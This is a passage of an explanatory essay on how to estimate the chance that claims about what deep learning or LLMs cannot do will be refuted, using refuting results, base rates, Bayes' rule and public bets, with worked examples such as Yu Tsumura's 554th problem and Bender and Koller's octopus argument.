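# How to weigh a new claim that deep learning cannot do something

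## What a limit claim says and what calibration asks of you

A limit claim is a statement that a kind of AI system does not, will not or cannot have a stated ability. Researchers, philosophers and journalists make such claims about neural networks, particularly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Some of these claims have held up, and others have failed within months. Forecasters have methods for turning such a claim into a probability, and the methods work the same way whether the reader hopes the claim is true or false.

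Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, made a limit claim in September 2026 in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Collins holds that frontier research depends on communities of people who together work out how to talk about problems nobody foresaw, and that a language model only imitates membership of such a community. How strongly should a reader have believed him on the day the article appeared?

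Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries people cannot in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. He puts chess, Go and much of molecular biology there. He doubts that computers can decide what counts as data in the first place. In his view, BACON, a 1980s AI program said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, only found a pattern in numbers that already fitted those laws.

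### Three readings of a limit claim

How far to believe Collins depends on which claim you take him to be making. The title uses "can't". According to the editor's summary above the article, AI "can never" make a genuine scientific discovery without involvement with practising scientists. In the article itself, Collins asks whether anyone can build machines that mimic human intelligence, which he thinks the open-ended kind of science requires, and answers "Not yet". A single new system could disprove "can never", but "not yet" would still be an accurate description of 2026.

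The weakest reading of a limit claim is that current systems do not do the task. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gave two examples in a November 2026 post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk had taken it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could) and no robot that comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Anyone can check such a claim the same day, and later progress, such as a robot matching an eight-year-old in 2029, would not make it false.

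The word "current" can mislead, though, because research papers often describe models that their developers have since replaced. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study, led by a Brown University researcher, of whether using AI for therapy breaches ethical standards. The researchers prompted models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were out of date by the time Axios wrote about the study.

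Someone making a dated claim goes further and predicts that systems of this kind will not do the task by a stated date. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that a superintelligent system could be a year to 18 months away. Anyone who flatly denies this is making a dated limit claim, that no such system will exist by April 2028. Neither Collins nor LeCun attached a date to his claim, so a reader has to supply one before assigning it a probability.

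The strongest reading is that systems of this kind cannot ever do the task. LeCun has also made a claim of this sort, that AI trained on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence. The Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, from IT之家, gives his supporting calculation. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second passing along the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. The calculation compares only raw quantities, not how much of either stream a learner can use. The claim also covers only models trained on text alone, so a model that also trains on images or video could not refute it.

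"Cannot" has a stricter sense in mathematics. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) contains a proof that, under stated conditions, no single transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) can be Turing complete on inputs of unbounded length. This means that it cannot carry out every computation that an idealised computer with unlimited memory can, even when it writes out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). A reader who accepts the conditions should be all but certain of the limit. But every exam, program and research problem that anyone will ever set has a finite length, so the theorem alone does not settle whether a transformer will fail at any of them.

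Other work separates what a transformer could compute from what training teaches it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares the predictions of seven theories on simple tasks such as Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Some of these tasks, including Parity, appear hard to learn even though a transformer with the right internal settings could solve them. Small transformers and large pretrained models each succeeded on some tasks where the other failed. A limit found in a small laboratory network may therefore not apply to a commercial model.

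One paper may mix several of these senses. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which argues that LLMs fail to generate scientific data beyond what they trained on, lists constraints that it traces to the architecture. One is that a model has no mechanism for planning or backtracking within a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. This leaves open what a model can do over thousands of passes. Another is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which the paper says is typically 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. That range describes particular products, and engineers can change it. A third is that a model cannot reason from first principles about situations for which it has no descriptive data, a claim that a test could contradict.

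*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief is about companies that infer "reasoning" from a good benchmark score, but the questions apply equally well to limit claims. If three models fail a test, that supports a statement about those three models, and concluding that deep learning can never do the task requires further argument.

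### The chance of refutation and the chance that the limit is real

The most useful thing a reader can produce from a limit claim is a probability that someone will refute it by a stated date, called the horizon. Refuting the claim means producing a refuting result, which is an observation, named in advance, that would show the claim to be false. The refuting result needs careful wording, because loose wording lets either side say it was right.

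This probability differs from the probability that the limit is real. If the limit is real, and the test does not let through false successes, nobody will ever refute the claim. If it is not real, somebody may still take a long time to do so. Hence:

P(refuted by the horizon) = P(limit not real) × P(refuted by the horizon, if the limit is not real)

Suppose a reader thinks a claimed limit has a 20% chance of being real, and that if it isn't, there is a 50% chance some system will do the task within two years. The chance of refutation within two years is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The claim therefore has a 60% chance of surviving, three times the chance that it is true. A forecaster who says "this will probably still stand in two years" may well think the limit isn't real, and a reader who takes the remark as support for "cannot ever" has misunderstood it. Over a longer period, the chance of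 refutation in this example rises towards a maximum of 80%.

A dated claim, such as "no system will do this by April 2028", is true exactly when nobody has refuted it by then. A claim that deep learning can never do something may be false even though nobody has refuted it yet. Repeated failures can make such a claim more probable, but observation alone can never prove it. Events can settle whether someone refutes it by a given date, so a forecaster can be right or wrong about that.

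### Credence, calibration and base rates

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so a 40% credence that a claim will be refuted is also a 60% credence that it will stand. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Because calibration is a property of many forecasts together, the refutation of one claim they gave a 40% chance of being refuted hardly counts against them, and it would take a long run of such forecasts, with nearly every claim refuted, to show that they were poorly calibrated.

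*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the original set-ups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. It fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. One expired finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent citations.

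The 44% of findings that expired is a base rate, meaning the share of cases in a reference class (a set of past cases with which one compares a new one) that turned out a given way. A reader who had given each of the 50 findings a 44% chance of expiring would have been perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not have shown which findings to doubt. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or making arithmetic errors in unfamiliar number bases. Those that persisted or strengthened were mostly about preferences and judgement, such as the tendency of a model that grades texts to favour its own. A forecaster who knew this in advance could have given the first group higher probabilities of expiring and the second group lower ones, and stayed calibrated. Scoring rules, which are formulas that grade stated probabilities against outcomes, reward this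 skill as well as calibration.

The 44% does not carry over directly to a claim like Collins's. Many of the 50 findings concern biases or flattery, which are not limits in the sense used here. Queen and Zou also followed a trend across a panel of models, whereas a single system that does the task refutes "cannot ever", possibly long before the trend fades. The study is also new, and it appeared as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. Turner (2026) fairly replies in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that months of review would probably have made the results stale before anyone read them.

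### The outside view and the inside view

A forecast from base rates is an outside view, which relies on the outcomes of similar past cases, while an inside view relies on the details and causes of the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the difference with a story about himself, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes from a 2023 interview.

About fifty years earlier, Kahneman was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group at the Hebrew University. He asked everyone to write down separately when the group would hand a finished book to the Ministry of Education, and every answer fell between one and a half and two and a half years. One member was an expert on curricula, and Kahneman asked him how other groups had fared from the same stage. He said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven or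 eight years, though few had taken more than ten. He rated the present group slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate. Kahneman says that the correct answer was evident to them at the time and that "idiotically, I didn't act on it."

In the expert's class of cases, the chance of finishing the book was close to zero within two and a half years and a little under 60% within ten. An inside view of a limit claim looks at how a transformer computes or, as Collins does, at where human knowledge resides. An outside view looks at what became of earlier claims like it. An inside view can be optimistic, as in the textbook story, or pessimistic, as in Collins's conclusion about machines. Details still matter when taking the outside view. In the textbook story, "slightly below average" was a good reason to go a little lower than the base rate. EA Forum's *Inside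 vs. outside view* warns that writers also use the two terms for other contrasts, such as that between a person's private reasoning and a view that takes other people's opinions into account.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To move from a starting probability to one that takes account of the details, forecasters use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Its simplest form uses odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A 20% chance that a limit is real is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

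odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the limit is real than if it is not.

A reader might give a claimed limit a 20% chance of being real and, if it is not real, a 50% chance of being refuted within two years. If two years pass and no system has done the task, the reader has seen an outcome that was certain if the limit is real and had a 50% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the odds that the limit is real rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which moves the probability from 20% to 33%. Assuming again a 50% chance of refutation in the next two years if the limit is not real, the overall chance of refutation in that period is two thirds of 50%, or 33%, down from 40%.

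Evidence against the limit works the same way. Suppose a system now does an easier version of the task, and the reader judges this half as probable if the limit is real as if it is not. The ratio is 0.5, so the odds return to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however impressive it looks. Multiplying ratios is correct only if each takes account of the evidence already counted. For example, five failures by similar models on the same test are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

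### What goes into an estimate

To estimate how likely Collins's claim is to be refuted, a reader needs a result that would refute it and a deadline. The result might be that, by the end of 2029, specialists in some field have adopted a concept that a language model proposed for something they had no word for. The reader also needs a reference class, such as earlier claims that LLMs could not do some kind of intellectual work, and a starting probability based on how often those claims were refuted within the same length of time. The reader then adjusts that probability for the evidence specific to this case, which includes Collins's argument about human groups and the results of any serious attempt to get a model to do such work. On the day the article came out, most of that evidence was Collins's argument, so the estimate should have stayed fairly close to the starting probability unless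 such an argument was much more likely to be made if the limit is real than if it is not.

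## Naming the result that would refute the claim

The refuting result suggested above for Collins's claim is that specialists adopt a concept from a language model by the end of 2029. That is still too vague to settle an argument, because it leaves open how many specialists have to adopt the concept and whether it counts if a researcher asked the model for fifty concepts and kept the one that worked. Somebody has to decide such details before the evidence comes in.

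### A checklist

Suppose a columnist writes that language models can't really do mathematical proofs. No result could refute this, because the columnist can always reply that a model's proof was not "really" one. Specifying seven things would make the claim refutable.

| What to fix | What to ask | One version for the claim about proofs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which models, and with which tools? | Any language model on public sale, without web search or theorem-proving software |
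| Task | What exactly must the system do? | Prove ten statements in group theory that specialists wrote for the test and have not published |
| Threshold | How good is good enough? | Complete and correct proofs of at least eight of the ten |
| Attempts | How many tries, and which of them count? | Five tries at each statement, of which four must succeed |
| Elicitation | What help may people give the model? | One general prompt, with no hints and no training on the statements |
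| Judge | Who decides, and on what evidence? | Two group theorists who read the proofs without knowing who or what wrote them |
| Horizon | By when? | 31 December 2027 |

The new claim is that no system will pass this test by the end of 2027, and a single pass would refute it. If the columnist rejects some of the terms, the objections will show what the original sentence meant.

Elicitation means the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) used to draw an ability out of a model. Tools and attempts have their own rows because so many disputes depend on them. In 2026 mathematicians at a workshop in Leipzig wrote 100 questions at least as hard as those in a doctoral dissertation. Five models each tried every question once and together left 41 unsolved, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Large language models solve high level math problems* (2026).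 After further testing, only two remained unsolved. Anyone who had claimed after the first round that leading models could not solve those 41 questions would have been wrong about 39.

Whether a single success refutes a claim depends on how the claim is worded. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician, wrote a problem for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, and GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts, as NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports. That success refutes the claim that no model could solve the problem, provided the model neither guessed the answer nor found it somewhere. It doesn't refute the claim that no model could solve the problem reliably, which the ten failures support.

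The "bare model" can be hard to identify. According to Scientific American, a leading system for mathematics such as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is several models working together in a way that outsiders cannot inspect. A claim about a named product, as customers get it, is easier to check.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has good examples of well-specified forecasts. It lists ten in five categories, each with an easier task rated about 80% likely and a harder one rated about 20% likely. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The forecaster rules out special fine-tuning and allows only a generic scaffold, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The judging is less satisfactory, because the forecaster scored the predictions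 personally in August 2026, with a lot of help from two AI models.

The claimant's reason for believing in the limit should decide most of the conditions a refuting result must meet. Someone who thinks the transformer design prevents long chains of deduction is making a claim about the model without a theorem prover, so a success with one would not refute it. Someone who thinks companies will still need human mathematicians should allow every tool a company would buy.

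### Yu Tsumura's 554th problem

The mathematician Yu Tsumura published problem 554 on his website years before the first LLM chatbots. It concerns a group, which is a set whose elements one can multiply and invert. Two elements, x and y, generate the whole group, and they satisfy xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y. The task is to prove that the group is trivial, meaning that x and y both equal the identity element, 1.

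A proof takes only a few lines. By the first relation, putting x on the left of y² and x⁻¹ on the right gives y³. Doing this to y⁸ three times gives y¹², then y¹⁸, then y²⁷. But the second relation makes x³ equal to yx²y⁻¹, and since y and y⁻¹ cancel when they surround a power of y, three rounds must give the same result as two. So y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and therefore y⁹ = 1. Applying the first relation to y⁶ gives y⁹, which is 1, so y⁶ = 1. Since y⁹ and y⁶ are both 1, y³ = 1. Applying the first relation to y² gives y³, so y² = 1 as well, and therefore y = 1. The second relation then becomes x² = x³, so x = 1.

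Anyone can check these steps, but it is hard to see in advance that one should start with y⁸. Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, gave the problem to 16 models between 28 July and 3 August 2025, including o3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4. They gave each model one attempt with the same short prompt and told those with web access not to look the problem up. All 16 failed. Frieder and Hart found an unjustified assumption in six answers and an algebra error in five. They suspect that a model either makes a mistake before it reaches the useful identities or has never learned to search far enough to find them.

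The paper specifies most of the checklist items. The system is an off-the-shelf LLM without tools, and Frieder and Hart expect that a model with access to an automated theorem prover would succeed. They also exclude picking the best of several attempts, because they consider a model with that procedure added to be a different model. But they admit that commercial products may already do this internally, so they could not apply the exclusion consistently.

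The paper's threshold is less clear. The title says that no model solved the problem, the abstract says that no model can "readily" solve it, and the results section says that a model must answer correctly most of the time. One attempt per model tests the title's claim directly, but it is weak evidence about any one model's usual performance, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing a single attempt.

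Within months there were reports that GPT-5 Pro, a newer OpenAI model, had solved the problem. The reports don't make the paper's title false, because the title describes what 16 models did in one week of 2025. Frieder and Hart had also predicted such a result, expecting developers to adapt their models to the problem soon after the paper drew attention to it. The reports do count against reading the paper as showing that LLMs can't solve such problems at all.

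The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*. It covers 31 models from 2025 and 2026, and according to its abstract, no existing off-the-shelf LLM can "stably" solve the problem. Adding newer models is fair, and necessary for a claim about existing models. Replacing "solved" with "aced" is harder to judge. The 2025 paper already required a correct answer most of the time, and if "stably" means the same, the new wording only makes an old condition more prominent. But Frieder and Hart could not have used their 2025 title if one of the 16 models had found a proof in its single attempt, while one proof would not refute the 2026 claim. I would treat the 2026 claim as a new one, which needs its own date and a number for "stably", such as eight successes in ten attempts.

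The 2025 paper also predicts that people will keep finding problems on which LLMs struggle across the board. Nothing could refute this prediction, because it specifies no date or kind of problem. The 2026 abstract suggests a way to repair it. The researchers found problem 554 by going through more than 300 group theory problems. Few produced consistent failures across models, and none of the others that did was as sophisticated as 554. Repeating such a search every year, with the same number of problems and the same rule for what counts as failure, would show whether such problems are running out.

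### Refinement and moving the test

One way to tell a refinement from a moved test is to apply the new wording to the systems people have already tested. If every verdict stays the same, the author has only made the claim more precise, but if a system that had passed now fails, the author has replaced the claim. Replacing a claim is legitimate, since people learn from results what they should have asked. But the old claim should still be recorded as refuted, and the new one should not get credit for the tests the old one survived. A change that makes the author's own claim easier to refute needs much less suspicion.

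Enthusiasts also change their tests, often by moving the date. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, calls this the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back. He is right about the date, but the newer prediction also leaves out physical work. A scorer should count the first as a miss and start a new entry for the second.

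### The prompts in Bender and Koller's paper

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue for a much stronger kind of limit. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. They argue that such a system cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, because it sees only the form of language.

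The main illustration in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" is a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages of the two English speakers stranded there. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer vague praise. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help her.

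These examples are all in *Climbing towards NLU*, though people sometimes attribute them to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a better-known 2021 paper that Bender also co-wrote. *Climbing towards NLU* also has two appendices in which Bender and Koller tried prompts on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

An appendix to "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) describes a test in which GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". Correct sums from a model trained only to predict text would refute the broader claim. GPT-3, released the same year and trained that way, could already do small sums, and current models do far harder mathematics.

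Bender and Koller's claim is false as written, because the only condition in the sentence is the word "pure", and GPT-3 met their own definition of a language model. Defenders may be right that Bender and Koller had some unstated condition in mind. They argue that the pair cannot have meant that no model could memorise "three plus five equals eight" from its training text.

For the other appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with the bear. Its answers included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and placing the sticks over one's head. Later models give sensible advice, although the prompt has no single right answer, because the usual guidance is to play dead when a grizzly attacks and to fight back against a black bear. Bender and Koller used GPT-2 as a stand-in for the octopus, and wrote that the amount of text a system sees makes no difference to their argument.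 This weakens the defence that a modern model's success is not evidence about the octopus because the model has read survival guides, whereas the octopus had read only the messages of two people.

The defence works better for two thought experiments in the body of the paper. In one, a model learns only from Java code, without inputs or outputs, and must then work out what a program prints. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Today's models can do both tasks, but their training data include programs with their outputs and pictures with captions, which Bender and Koller accept as a possible source of meaning. Critics answer that engineers have attached image encoders to text models, without changing the text models' internal settings, and that the combinations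 can answer questions about pictures. But the parts connecting the two learned from pictures paired with text, so this isn't the experiment Bender and Koller described.

Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and unfair, since the tests are meant to show what the training data lack. An experimenter could train a model on Java with every output removed, but would first have to decide whether to delete programmers' comments, which often mention what a program should print. Bender and Koller also discuss the short automatic tests that programmers store with their code. They say a model could learn from these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them, and it would then have had more than form to learn from.

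### When the author names no refuting result

Bender and Koller came close to naming a result that would refute their main thesis. They write that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples, became as accurate as systems trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But in the next sentence they suggest that the lesson would instead be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Elsewhere they write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". If a system passed a test, a defender of the thesis could always say that the test was not sensitive enough.

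A reader can split a claim like this into parts that a test could settle, as with the sum, the bear and the Java programs, and give each part its own probability. The author doesn't have to agree to the split, but the reader should then say that the probabilities are for the reader's version of the claim. Alternatively, the reader can leave the claim whole and give it little weight as a forecast. If the thesis is equally compatible with a model that gives good advice about bears and one that gives bad advice, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that question. A reader in 2020 who took it as a reason to expect bad advice for years to come was adding a prediction that the thesis didn't contain.

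One can object that it is too strict to require a refuting result, because a claim about understanding may be meaningful even though no single test would decide it. A teacher who wants to know whether a child understands fractions tries several kinds of question, asks for an explanation and watches for memorised tricks. No one answer settles the matter, but the teacher's conclusion is still about something real. Tests of language models need the same care. Bender and Koller cite work on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When the researchers added altered copies of the questions with one part negated, its score fell to chance, because it had been relying on words that tended to give away the answer.

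Some philosophers go further and hold that behaviour can never be enough to show understanding. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. The answers are fluent, but in Searle's view nothing in the room understands Chinese. Someone who accepts this can agree with an enthusiast about everything a model will ever do and still deny that it understands. In a LessWrong discussion, *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, one commenter noticed that the two sides had much the same picture of GPT-2's abilities but were using the word "understand" differently.

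This objection shows that the claim is meaningful, but it doesn't make the claim a prediction. Someone who relies on many pieces of evidence should still be able to say which of them would lower their confidence. Bender and Koller's advice supports this, since they recommend testing a model on many tasks and analysing its successes as carefully as its errors. If no pattern of results would lower someone's confidence, the dispute is about how to use a word, and a reader who wants to know what models will be able to do can leave it aside. Bender has continued to make the argument in later lecture slides, which include a part on why language models don't "understand".

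### Bets as advance commitments

Both sides of a public bet must agree on its terms in advance. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks. Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

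At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of eight successes is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. It favours Marcus at any lower probability, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of what he expects, and the terms include a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation.

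Six of the tasks ask for what an ordinary adult or an expert can do, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, make a Nobel-calibre discovery and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs eight, so even if AI systems manage the six easier tasks and the conversion of proofs, he would win the bet only if a panel judged some book, screenplay or discovery good enough for a prize.

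The two men will agree on the members of the panel, which has broad discretion. The panel must decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. These terms cover most of the checklist, but the panel has to judge feasibility as well as actual results.

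After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of converting proofs, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it. The test now uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI has to convert all of them. The proofs may rely only on theorems that are already in formal mathematics libraries or within a limited amount of further reading. This makes the task easier for an AI, so Marcus is more likely to lose. The change is fair, although the limit on further reading had not yet been announced.

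The bet has more than a year to run. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet and the panel will decide. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, the site's forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs by then. They expected AI to solve some of the tasks within a few years but doubted that it would solve eight by the end of 2027.

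When the refuting result is stated as a number, anyone can check it, so no panel is needed. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. One event was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Another was a training run that used more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations or a billion dollars' worth of hardware. But the disagreement was about how soon general intelligence would arrive, and a model might pass 80% on exam questions without bringing it much closer.

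In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a three-year bet on the American economy in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. *zeshen's Shortform* lists the conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. Most are so wide that AI could change the economy a great deal without deBoer losing. Economic output, for example, may be up to 35% higher than in February 2026, which would take growth of more than 10% a year. But deBoer also loses if any single occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except this one, because some categories are so small that one of them could lose half its jobs anyway.

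## Choosing a reference class and counting outcomes in it

Once a forecaster has specified what result would refute a claim and by when, they can ask how often similar claims have been refuted within the same length of time. Planners use a similar method, called reference class forecasting, to predict the cost of roads and railways, and most of it carries over to claims about what deep learning cannot do.

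### The method as planners use it

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in 1979, arguing that forecasters go wrong chiefly because they neglect how similar cases turned out. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg sets out three steps in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster first finds a class of similar past projects, large enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. They then work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed, and finally judge where the new project belongs in the distribution.

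For British road schemes, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used a reference class of 172 completed projects, four in five of which overran their budgets by no more than 32%. A manager who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore add 32% to the estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million. The manager doesn't have to predict strikes or bad weather, because the past overruns already include their effects.

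The first practical use of this method was in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Reviewers who applied the figures for past rail projects concluded that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) splits the last step into three. Planners first guess where the new project falls. They then estimate how well such guesses have matched outcomes in the past, as a correlation between 0 and 1, and move the guess towards the class average accordingly. If the guess is $4 billion, the average is $7 billion and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected forecast is

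7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = 5.2, or $5.2 billion.

With a correlation of 0 the forecast is simply the average, and with a correlation of 1 the guess stands unchanged.

Flyvbjerg concedes two weaknesses of reference class forecasting, and both matter for AI. The method can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past, and a good reference class is harder to find when the technology is new.

For limit claims, the reference class consists of past claims rather than past projects. The outcome to record is whether someone refuted each claim and, if so, how long after publication. Suppose 40% of the claims in a class were refuted within two years, and a reader feels strongly that the new claim has a 90% chance of being refuted in that time. If the reader's past feelings have had a correlation of only 0.3 with outcomes, the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (90 − 40), or 55%. This estimate is rough,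 because the formula suits quantities such as costs better than probabilities. Few people know their own correlation, which is a reason to assume a low one.

### Four candidate classes

| Class | What it includes | Size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every published claim that AI cannot do something | Papers, essays and posts about any task and any kind of system | Very large | Very different claims share one average |
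| Claims tied to a named test | Claims that models fail a particular benchmark, problem or prompt | Large | Authors often pick a test because current models have just failed it |
| Claims about one architecture | Claims that transformers, or models trained only on text, lack some ability | Small | Many have no date and no agreed refuting result |
| Formal impossibility proofs | Theorems about what a network can compute or learn under stated conditions | Small | No experiment refutes a correct theorem |

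One survey gives a rough size for the broadest class. *LLLMs* (2025) used keywords and a language model to search 250,000 research papers and found 14,648 on the limitations of LLMs, dated from 2022 to early 2025. Reasoning was the most common topic, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. Many of these papers make no limit claim in the sense used here. For example, a paper on how attackers can trick a model may not name anything that models cannot do. The search also left out newspaper articles and blog posts, where some of the boldest claims appear.

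Claims tied to a named test are the easiest to score, because people who disagree about AI can usually agree on whether a model solved Yu Tsumura's 554th problem. But these claims aren't a representative sample of deep learning's limits. A problem that models solve on the first try doesn't lead to a paper, and one that looks out of reach for decades to come may not interest people who build tests. A reference class of such claims therefore probably contains too many tasks just beyond the models of the day, which the next model is most likely to solve.

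Bender and Koller's argument about systems trained only on text and LeCun's argument both belong with the claims about one architecture. Such claims are the most informative about what deep learning can do in the long run, but they give a forecaster few outcomes to count. Developers also change their systems before a claim is settled, by adding image encoders or search tools, and someone then has to decide whether the new system still has the architecture the claim was about.

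The formal proofs should be counted separately. A theorem stays true unless its proof contains an error, so almost none are later overturned. That rate is almost no evidence about whether the conclusions people draw from theorems will hold up. For example, the claim that transformers will never write a correct compiler belongs in a class with other ordinary limit claims, even when someone infers it from the Turing-completeness proof.

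A narrow reference class can leave the rate uncertain because it has few cases, while a broad one can mix claims with very different rates. Suppose a narrow class has 20 claims, 10 of which were overturned within two years. The observed rate is 50%, but the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. In a class of 2,000 claims, 1,000 of which were overturned in that time, the range shrinks to about 48% to 52%. But perhaps half of the 2,000 claims are about slips such as miscounted letters, and 80% of those were overturned, while the other half are about open-ended research, and only 20% of those were. The 50% rate then fits neither kind of claim.

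*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, suggests a reference class of at least 20 to 30 past projects, and more if possible. A reader could start with the narrowest class of limit claims that reaches this number and then widen it one feature at a time, for example by adding claims about image generators to claims about LLMs. If the rate hardly changes, the extra cases are useful. If it changes a lot, that feature matters, and the reader should check whether the new claim is more like the original cases or the added ones. This procedure leaves less room for argument, though sensible people will still sometimes choose different classes.

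### What people have counted so far

Nobody appears to have published a count of how claims about AI's limits turned out. The closest is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, which extracts 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and Marcus came out more right than wrong. But the posts also cover AI companies and the direction of the industry, so the result doesn't show how often claims about AI's limits prove right. Many of the claims probably also repeat one another, since there are nearly five per post.

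Queen and Zou's study is more careful, but it also covers much besides limits. Until someone counts limit claims and their refutations properly, any refutation rate for them is a guess, and the rates in the worked examples here are illustrative.

### Fixing the inclusion rule

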